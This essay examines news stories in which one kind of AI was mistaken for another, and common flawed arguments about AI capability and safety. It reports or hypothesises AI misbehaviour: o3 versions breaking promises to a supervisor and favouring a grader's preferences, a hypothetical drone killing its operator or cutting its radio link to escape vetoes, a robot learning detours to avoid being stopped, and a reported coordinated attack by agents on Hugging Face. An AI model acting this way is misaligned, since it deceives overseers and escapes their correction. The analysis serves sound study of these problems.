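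## News events in which one kind of AI was mistaken for another

Journalists often have to describe an AI system within hours, before anyone outside the company or army that runs it can examine it. The kind of system involved was central to four widely reported stories between 2017 and 2026, about two negotiating bots at Facebook, a US Air Force drone, a quarrel over missile defence and an American strike on a school in Iran. All four became famous because they were striking, so they can't show how often reporters misidentify the kind of system, and a wrong headline doesn't prove that its readers believed it. But they can help show which claims about danger depended on a mistake and which were still valid after it was corrected.

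### Facebook's negotiating bots

In June 2017, *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* described research by Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology on training chatbots to negotiate. By the end of July the headlines were much more alarming. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* collected several, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins", a reference to the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

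The bots were small neural networks that produced text. They first learned from human conversations about how to divide a few objects, then practised by reinforcement learning, earning points for the objects they won. Their sentences became garbled because, as Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, put it in a remark quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, "There was no reward to sticking to English language".

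Developers who train chatbots by RLHF often guard against such drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β log(π / p₀)

In this formula, r is the ordinary reward, π is the probability that the model now gives to its reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave to the same reply before reinforcement learning. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Suppose a garbled reply gets 3 extra points of reward, and training has raised its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. The ratio π/p₀ is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is about 9.2, so with β = 0.5 the penalty is 4.6 points, which is more than the 3 points gained.

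The researchers simply reprogrammed the bots to use only English, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (Sneha, 2017). Sneha adds that the bots were part of a research project, that Facebook had never released them to its users, and that earlier bots had invented languages too.

The claim that engineers had panicked was based on the idea of a machine with its own plans, which would use a private language to keep secrets. In a system trained to earn points, such a language suggests that the engineers left something out of the reward.

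Although the task was a toy one, two things the bots did are better reasons for concern than a shutdown that never happened. Netimperative reports that some of the garbled conversations ended in a successful deal, so a person reading along could not easily have checked what the bots were agreeing to. The bots had also learned to feign interest in an object they didn't want so that they could "compromise" later by giving it up. A bot can learn to bluff like this without any hidden motive if bluffing earns points.

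### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published summary of the talk, reproduced in Willison (2023), described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final permission for each strike. According to the summary, training had "reinforced" the drone for destroying the sites, and it attacked the human when the human refused permission.

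Nobody had run this test. On 2 June the society added a correction, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes. In it, Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told The War Zone that the service had not run any such simulation. The Air Force also explained the remarks slightly differently, saying they "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim*. Outlets that had repeated the story then had to correct it, as Jalopnik did in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

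The main mistake was to take an imagined system for a real one, but at least one organisation also got the kind of system wrong. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) put the story under the heading of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. But the drone's behaviour in the story came from reinforcement in training, which makes it an RL controller, and it produced no text or pictures.

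The imagined drone understood its situation and failed because of how it was scored. A reader who thought it worked like ChatGPT might draw the wrong conclusion and expect it to misread an order or invent a missile site.

An invented example shows how the score could produce this result. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids strikes on four. A drone that obeys earns 60 points. If killing the operator removes the veto, a drone that does so earns 100, and training will favour the attack unless the penalty for it exceeds 40 points. Even with a large penalty, the drone might learn to cut the radio link instead, which would also stop the vetoes. Giving points only for strikes the operator has approved works better, because killing the operator would then stop the drone from earning any more points.

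Training would produce this strategy only if the simulator included the operator as something the drone could shoot at, and the drone could fire without permission once the operator was gone. An engineer could rule out either condition. Hamilton, quoted by Mezha.Media, maintained that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that this was a "plausible outcome". That is a reasonable claim about badly designed rewards. But the story had spread as the result of a test. After the correction, it was an argument that readers had to judge by its assumptions, and it gave no evidence of how often real training goes wrong in this way.

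### Claude and the incoming missile

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was about a real LLM and a real contract. When the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to label the company a "supply chain risk", Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes". It insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 4 March.

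The Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled partly over a hypothetical missile attack. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reported that in early December the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were on their way and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view disputed this and said Anthropic had made an offer on missile defence. A February article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed the conversation in January and said the question was whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile.

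An LLM is an odd choice for guiding a missile interceptor. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If a chatbot takes three seconds to compose a reply, the missile moves about 5 kilometres in that time, and a feedback controller could correct the interceptor's course many times. The Phalanx gun can fire at a missile without an LLM, using only radar and set criteria.

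Michael's later remarks suggest he had a more suitable kind of software in mind. He told Pirate Wires that AI might tell a decoy from a warhead, or choose a weapon to suit the missile's path, in the 90 seconds available. The first is a task for a classifier trained on sensor readings, and the second is a task for a planning program. In comments reported by SecurityWeek, he said that "we need AI for things like Golden Dome", President Trump's proposed missile shield, and described a laser that could shoot down drones while soldiers slept.

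These remarks shift from Claude to AI in general. If another program would sort the warheads and steer the interceptor, Anthropic's refusal would not leave the country undefended. The company's terms would matter so much only if the defence depended on Claude.

Michael may not have thought a chatbot could steer an interceptor. A negotiator may choose an extreme case to find out what a contract forbids, and missile defence is a fair test of a ban on fully autonomous weapons, whatever software is involved. An LLM could also help with slower work, such as summarising intelligence or writing code for the shield. The published accounts come from people on the two sides and don't establish what either man pictured.

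Other people drew the opposite conclusion from the dispute, that chatbots were too weak for war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported in March that some experts blamed years of industry marketing for persuading the government to use the technology in high-stakes tasks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to using generative AI to choose targets, arguing that it is a flawed technology whose outputs are often only 50% accurate. Such a figure depends heavily on the task, and a model that is unreliable at picking targets may still be very good at other military tasks.

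By August, officials were testing whether Anthropic's model Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, and a senior official who had recently left told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Little of the Pentagon's earlier spending on AI was planned with such abilities in mind. The loose description of Claude's maker as a weapons supplier was therefore closer to the truth than a technical correction in March would have suggested. Breaking into a network consists largely of reading and writing code, which LLMs do well, although they are poorly suited to hitting a missile.

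### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission found that an American strike had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Within days, people asked whether a chatbot had chosen the target.

The suspicion had a basis. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relayed a report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Olson introduced Claude as the same model that can help someone draft a marketing email. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also just quarreled publicly about autonomous weapons.

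The military planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude as one component. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a program that merges data and supports decisions. A Washington Post article, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Accounts of Claude's role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven, whereas The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

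#### The first correction

Early on, a former senior defence official warned in the Washington Post article against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. The school had once been part of a naval base. By 2016 it had its own walls and entrances, but analysts either missed the change or failed to enter it in the targeting database.

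heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that, contrary to widespread early reports, the chatbot Claude had apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* noted that the attack may not have involved the part of Maven that used Claude. The evidence was incomplete, and in June Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

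Albergotti suggested that AI might have prevented the strike. Software that compares satellite images can detect a new wall or entrance, but reviewers normally request such a comparison only after noticing something odd. Experts did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab.

#### The second correction

In the autumn, reports on the Pentagon's internal inquiry again suggested that software had played a larger part in the strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

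Some of those staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on each target, according to US officials quoted in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

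If these accounts are right, professional users had a wrong mental model of a system they relied on to choose targets. They knew the product's name and purpose and could operate it, but they expected it to perform a check that it did not perform. They could make this mistake without confusing the system with a chatbot. The programmer in Sanchez and colleagues' example similarly expected a coding agent to leave private files alone.

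The headline "Humans — not AI — are to blame" was a good correction of the claim about Claude. It was too broad as a claim about AI, because Maven also falls under that word. The two corrections are compatible, since people can put an error into a database and software can then carry it into a list of targets. Different faults would also have left different evidence:

| Possible fault | What an inquiry would find | Evidence reported so far | Suitable remedy |
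|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invented the target | A military use that appears in no record | None; records already listed the site as military | Check every statement by an LLM against a source, or keep LLMs out of targeting |
| Software misread an image | A wrong label on a recent photograph | None | Better training data and testing |
| A record was out of date | Software correctly passing on an old entry | The missed 2019 warning and the old military label | Connect the databases and recheck old entries |
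| Staff trusted the software too much | Approval without a fresh check | Anonymous officials' accounts | Training, more reviewers and more time |

Someone who thought of Maven as a database could well have predicted this failure, because a database can return an entry that nobody has updated. Thinking of chatbots as databases does mislead people, as the Searchlight poll's respondents showed. But someone who thought of Maven as a chatbot would have looked for a hallucination and might have proposed banning Claude, which would have left the old record in place.

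Members of Congress were more precise than many headlines. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked the Pentagon whether AI, "including the use of Maven Smart System", had identified the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. Two senators' offices also raised issues that would matter even if Maven contained no AI. In July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter about target vetting, links between databases and the number of trained staff. In another letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target.

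Public records of AI incidents were slower to change. In June, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) still named the chatbot in its title, although its AI-generated summary described Claude's exact use as uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* names both systems and describes the targeting software only as "purportedly" AI-enabled. Researchers who count incidents by model name could get different totals from these two entries.

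Describing the software can't fully settle whether to blame AI, because that is partly a question about responsibility. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, discusses the Minab strike alongside American attacks in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that also killed civilians. That history makes it hard to treat Minab as a new kind of error, but software can make an old kind of error spread faster. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Rechecking them all at ten minutes each would have kept seven teams busy around the clock. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

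There is little sign so far that Maven makes strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, although results from an early version in a different conflict reveal little about its use in Iran. The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by late November, so the account of staff trusting Maven too much rests on unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or the people who used it.

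### From Skynet to chatbots

The comparisons changed between these stories. In 2017 headline writers compared a text-producing program to Skynet. In 2023 an organisation classified an imaginary reinforcement-learning drone as generative AI, and in 2026 many people suspected Claude before they had heard of Maven. This fits the Pew finding that chatbots are now the first kind of AI that comes to mind for many Americans. But the technology also changed, and some of the new vocabulary was accurate. In 2026, unlike in 2017, a general-purpose chatbot was part of the targeting system that helped plan American air strikes.

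A content analysis could separate the two explanations. Researchers would draw a large sample of articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and at least two people would independently classify each article by the same written rules. They would have to record both the term the reporter used and the kind of system involved, because "chatbot" should appear more often once there are more chatbots to write about. If the share of articles about drones that mention generative AI rose from 1% to 10%, they would need to know how many of those articles were about drones that contained an LLM. The analysis would cover only what reporters wrote, so learning what readers took from the articles would require asking them.

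Older machines would be especially hard to classify. O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes* disaster of 1988, which happened "without any AI to speak of at the time", and reports that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Kahn and colleagues cite the same disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. A coder who followed O'Connor would record a human error with no AI involved, while one who followed Kahn and colleagues would record a failure of people working with an automated system.

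## How mistaken models enter arguments about capability and safety

A mistake about how AI works affects public debate only when someone draws a conclusion from it. Many popular arguments about what AI can do or how dangerous it is start with a true statement about one kind of system, then rely on an unstated premise that is true only of another kind. Other arguments concern only LLMs but confuse the training process with the finished product, or skill with intention.

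### Lin's taxonomy of mistakes about LLMs

Lin sorts common mistakes about LLMs using four distinctions:

- Pretraining is different from the finished product, which may include fine-tuning, search and other tools.
- The probabilities that a model has learned are different from any one answer that software picks by using them.
- What the weights retain from training is different from the text of the current conversation, and both are different from notes that the product stores separately.
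- Skill at a task is different from agency, which means having beliefs and intentions of one's own.

Lin then lists six misconceptions, each of which contains some truth but blurs at least one of these distinctions.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Pretraining consists of predicting the next token | Training and the finished product |
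| LLMs give the average of the internet | Pretraining teaches a model which continuations are likely | Learned probabilities and a single answer |
| LLMs only repeat their training text | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Kinds of memory |
| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store notes | Kinds of memory |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Weights and outside filters |
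| LLMs think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill and agency |

Some of these slogans began as narrower claims. "Stochastic parrots" was originally shorthand for a critique of very large models that also covered the sources of their training text and the harm their output could do. In Lin's account, the phrase became a folk theory when people, including experts, detached it from that critique and used it as a complete description of LLMs.

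Lin found similar confusions in the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) tell authors that LLMs are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creativity as all or nothing, when it would be more useful to ask which tasks a system does reliably. SAGE also warns that some models may have no information from after a certain year, which is true of the weights but not of a chatbot that searches the web. The American Psychological Association warns that whoever runs an AI system will probably have access to what users enter. Lin thinks this overlooks large differences in how products store and reuse data.

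Lin chose these examples to illustrate the taxonomy, so they don't show how common the mistakes are. Some of the criticism is also severe. The APS statement that LLMs can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", for instance, is correct. Lin also approves of many of the rules, such as the requirement to check citations, and a rule can be sensible even if the explanation for it is poor. The explanations may not matter much in practice. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, but their rates of AI-assisted writing did not differ detectably from those of journals without them.

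### Five arguments and their unstated premises

Lin's taxonomy covers only LLMs, so it doesn't include arguments that mistakenly apply a claim about one kind of AI to another. The five arguments below are common in debates about AI, and each conclusion depends on a premise that people seldom state.

| Starting point | Unstated premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM learns by predicting words | A system can do only what its training task describes | It cannot plan or act |
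| Programmers made the chatbot | A program's behaviour comes from rules that its makers wrote | They can add a rule against bad behaviour |
| The system learned from reward | A system pursues whatever its training scored | It must maximise reward |
| A machine has no goals | Only something that wants to continue will resist a stop command | It will let people stop it |
| Driverless cars came late | Whatever delayed cars will delay other AI | Other AI will come late too |

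### "It only predicts words, so it cannot plan or act"

An LLM predicts the next token at each step, but the training task does not limit what the trained system can do. A network that has to predict the last line of a worked calculation will make smaller errors if it can do the calculation. Training on prediction can therefore produce other abilities, and developers add more with reinforcement learning and tools.

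Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets an LLM query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while LLMs without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. AlphaEvolve uses an LLM to guide an automated search for better solutions. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025, and it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on several.

By 2026, LLM agents could clearly plan and act. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a coordinated attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how their work would be scored.

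A careful sceptic can give up the claim about planning and still argue that LLMs extend patterns from their training data and do worse when a task departs from those patterns. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) defends this view. It cites a 2023 test in which models read short stories about a faux pas, such as a guest who tells the host that he dislikes apple pie without realising it is for dessert. Children identified the faux pas in twice as many stories as the models did. The paper also cites studies in which models did consistently worse when researchers replaced a familiar task with an unusual version of it. Doing sums in base 9 instead of base 10 would be an example.

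The 2023 scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The drop on unusual versions is a better argument because it concerns how far a skill extends. But it supports a different conclusion, that an agent may do something foolish in an unfamiliar situation. For safety, that can be worse than being unable to act, because people will already have given the agent responsibilities based on how it performed in familiar situations.

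### "Programmers made it, so they can add a rule"

This argument is sound for MiR's warehouse robot, because an engineer can enlarge the protective field if the robot stops too late. A third of respondents in the Searchlight poll thought programmers had also written rules for how chatbots write, and anyone who believes that will naturally expect a bad answer to be just as easy to fix.

An LLM's weights contain no rules that developers could edit to prevent dangerous advice. New instructions or fine-tuning make such advice less likely but do not rule it out, and a filter works outside the model.

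Lin illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese LLM whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Fine-tuning has also built some of the censorship into the weights, so the model avoids certain questions even without the filters. As a side effect, the model may stop reasoning step by step when a longer request includes a politically sensitive question. Outside groups that fine-tuned the model on factual answers or edited its weights report that it then answers such questions and largely keeps its other abilities.

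DeepSeek's developers changed what their model says, so the belief that makers can control a chatbot is partly right. But their control was weaker than a rule would be, because it also affected other behaviour and other people could undo it.

A rule enforced by software works well when the software can recognise the forbidden action exactly. To stop an agent from spending more than $500, a developer can have the payment program reject larger amounts, whatever the LLM writes. "Do not help with fraud" is harder to enforce, because some other system has to recognise fraud. If users send a million fraudulent requests and a filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 get through.

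Believing that a chatbot's answers come from rules can make people too calm about AI, because they expect faults to be easy to fix. It can also make them too suspicious of the company that made the chatbot. If every answer came from a rule, a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice would be doing what someone had told it to do, or at least what someone had neglected to forbid.

### "It learned from reward, so it must maximise reward"

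Many specialists have accepted the argument that a system trained with reward will come to aim at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, finds it in standard textbooks and admits that he believed it during his PhD on reinforcement learning theory. He argues that reward changes a system during training, but that this does not make reward the system's aim.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot could also press the button itself, but training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. If the network had acted on predictions about the button from the start, training could have strengthened that tendency instead. Reward can therefore become the network's aim, but the training method does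 not guarantee it.

Training can't distinguish between aims that earn the same reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then robots that seek reward, the goal or red things will all score equally well. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead.

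Some methods guarantee a program that maximises reward. One, value iteration, keeps an estimate of future reward for every possible situation and updates the estimates until they settle. The program then picks the action that leads to the highest estimate. Turner replies that such guarantees assume conditions that the real world does not meet, such as being able to try every action at least once. A robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

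Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, as in the training of the warehouse robot's RL controller. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. His claim is most plausible for programs that estimate future reward while they run and choose actions accordingly. Turner also said he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This is an important gap, since an LLM has already read about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins.

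Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested LLMs directly for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its output) and acts on beliefs about what that grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

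The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader and someone else had different preferences. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code, while the company's leaders preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The conflict was needed because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and change its style to please them.

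Højmark and colleagues measured the result as a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here R₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader likes the style and the leaders dislike it, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the opposite. If the rates are 80% and 50%, Δ is ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.4. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preferences over the leaders'.

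They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over training. Something about training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

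A second experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
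| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds in the table are calculated from the percentages. The late version broke its promise nearly as often before reading any of the documents, so the invented grader did not teach it to be dishonest. Its behavior changed substantially only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

These results show that training on reward can produce a model that pays close attention to what earns reward, but not that it must. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that outside researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues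 treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations and not in others.

The promise experiment also doesn't show the behaviour that Turner doubted. By his definition, a reward optimizer would reliably choose getting the reward over finishing the task when it could do only one. In the experiment, the model believed it would earn the reward by finishing the task, so it never faced that choice.

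### "It has no goals, so it will let people stop it"

Lin argues that LLMs have no unified beliefs or intentions, and recommends using words like "desire" only for carefully specified functions. That argument may well be correct, and if so, an LLM does not dread being switched off. But a machine can work against people who are trying to stop it without dreading anything.

Even classical autonomy can resist interference in a small way. Suppose someone grabs a warehouse robot from behind while its target speed is 1.5 metres per second. Its speed falls to zero, so the error is −1.5, and with a gain of K = 2 the commanded forward acceleration is 3 metres per second squared. The robot pushes against the person's hands, but it has no wish to get away, and cutting the power stops it at once.

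An RL controller can learn a more elaborate form of resistance. For example, a supervisor might stop the robot on one trip in ten, when it still has 60 points to earn, and the robot might be able to avoid this by taking a detour that loses it 1 point. The detour saves 6 points on average, so training will favour it if the simulator allows it. Engineers can remove the incentive, for instance by giving the robot the 60 points whenever the supervisor stops it, but only if they have thought of the problem.

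The promise experiment gives indirect evidence about whether LLM agents would accept a shutdown. Keeping a promise about a tool differs from accepting a shutdown, but both can prevent the model from finishing its task, and the late version of o3 usually broke the promise. Its behaviour also depended heavily on what it inferred the grader would reward. A model like that might obey a stop command when it infers that obedience is being graded and ignore one when it infers that only the finished task counts.

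People who make this argument have a stronger case when they discuss a system's abilities instead of its motives. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, and engineers can switch off its computer without reading that text. Each permission an agent receives makes this less reassuring. If an agent can run commands on the computer that hosts it, its developers need a stop control that it cannot access, whether or not it has goals.

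It would be equally wrong to conclude that LLMs must have an instinct for survival. The robot takes the detour because it would otherwise lose 60 points, and it would return to the shorter route if engineers changed the score and retrained it.

### "Driverless cars came late, so other AI will too"

Several companies promised driverless cars for around 2020, and in 2026 driverless taxis still operate only in certain places. Anyone who cites this delay to argue that chatbots, LLM agents and other AI will also be held up is assuming that they face the same obstacles.

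Much of what delayed driverless cars is specific to them. A driverless car has to deal with rare events in traffic, where a single mistake can kill someone, and its maker has to build vehicles and satisfy regulators. A chatbot company can release a new model to everyone on the same day, and a user who gets a bad answer can usually ignore it. Chatbots have reached far more people than driverless cars. Opinions of what LLMs can do also became outdated within months during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

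Someone could defend the argument as a point about forecasts instead of machines. Companies have reasons to exaggerate what they promise, whether they sell cars or chatbots. This is a fair reason for caution, and it requires no theory of how either technology works. But one technology's late arrival is a poor basis for a general rule, because generalising from the spread of chatbots would instead lead someone to predict that all AI arrives suddenly.

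The comparison with cars is stronger when it concerns the need for reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. To raise that 37% to 99%, it has to get each step right 99.99% of the time. Such tasks may well be slow to automate when errors are serious and hard to undo, as they are in surgery. The comparison fits programming less well, because an agent can run tests, find its mistake and try again.

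### How people extend one result to another task

People who reason from cars to chatbots see an AI system succeed or fail at one thing and infer how AI will do at something else. Experimenters have studied this kind of inference on a smaller scale.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind these inferences the human generalization function. They asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. The change in belief is

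Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

where b(x) is the first estimate for question x and b(x | x′) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. They saw no connection, for instance, between a question about a television comedy and an arithmetic problem. According to a statistical model fitted to the responses, a wrong answer was more likely to change someone's belief about another question (46%) than a right answer was (32%).

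Some of the inferences that people did make were wrong. When the LLM Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore perform worse in use. For example, one LLM might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user may sensibly give the first only arithmetic problems but trust the second with all of mathematics, including the elementary calculus it can't do.

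One study reports that when mistakes were weighted very heavily, GPT-4 matched people's expectations worse than seven other models, most of them much smaller. The evidence for this is weak, because under that weighting a model's score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions it got wrong. That average was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, one of the smallest models. The researchers also estimated these doubts with a statistical model rather than asking people about GPT-4. The more striking result is that average doubt was below 40% for all eight models, so people would have expected correct answers to most of the questions each model got wrong.

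In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge AI by what is hard for humans. They gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems, and it got 82% right, compared with 67% for the people who took the same test. How hard a problem was for people had no detectable relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. Yet 911 other participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find hard. This relation was about half as strong as in predictions about a human (a coefficient of −0.32 against −0.65), but in accurate predictions it would have been close to zero.

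The participants also inferred the most from failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones. That is reasonable when judging people, since a student who cannot add is unlikely to be good at algebra. It can lead people to underestimate or overestimate an LLM, because a chatbot that writes good software or passes a business exam may still miscount the letters in a word.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in a field experiment with Dewey, a real chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents some of Dewey's useless answers, although most of its answers were very useful. One group saw mistakes that a person might make. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and the chatbot explains where to install one. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as a reply about baby food. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as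 equally useless, but belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more in the group that saw the strange ones. Only 39% of that group then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

LLMs now make fewer elementary mistakes than the older models in these experiments, but people may still draw inferences about them in the same way. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such expectations are mistaken because AI lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance. For example, a student who gets a D on a midterm usually notices the problem and works harder, but current models are worse at compensating for their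 weaknesses.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how people judge an AI that does several tasks. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, and the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. When a participant's rating of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

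Biswas and colleagues say that rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because the same system did all the tasks, and a good record in grammar is some evidence that its maker is competent. Carrying over a third of one's opinion between tasks might be reasonable for an LLM, though it would be harder to justify between an LLM and a car.

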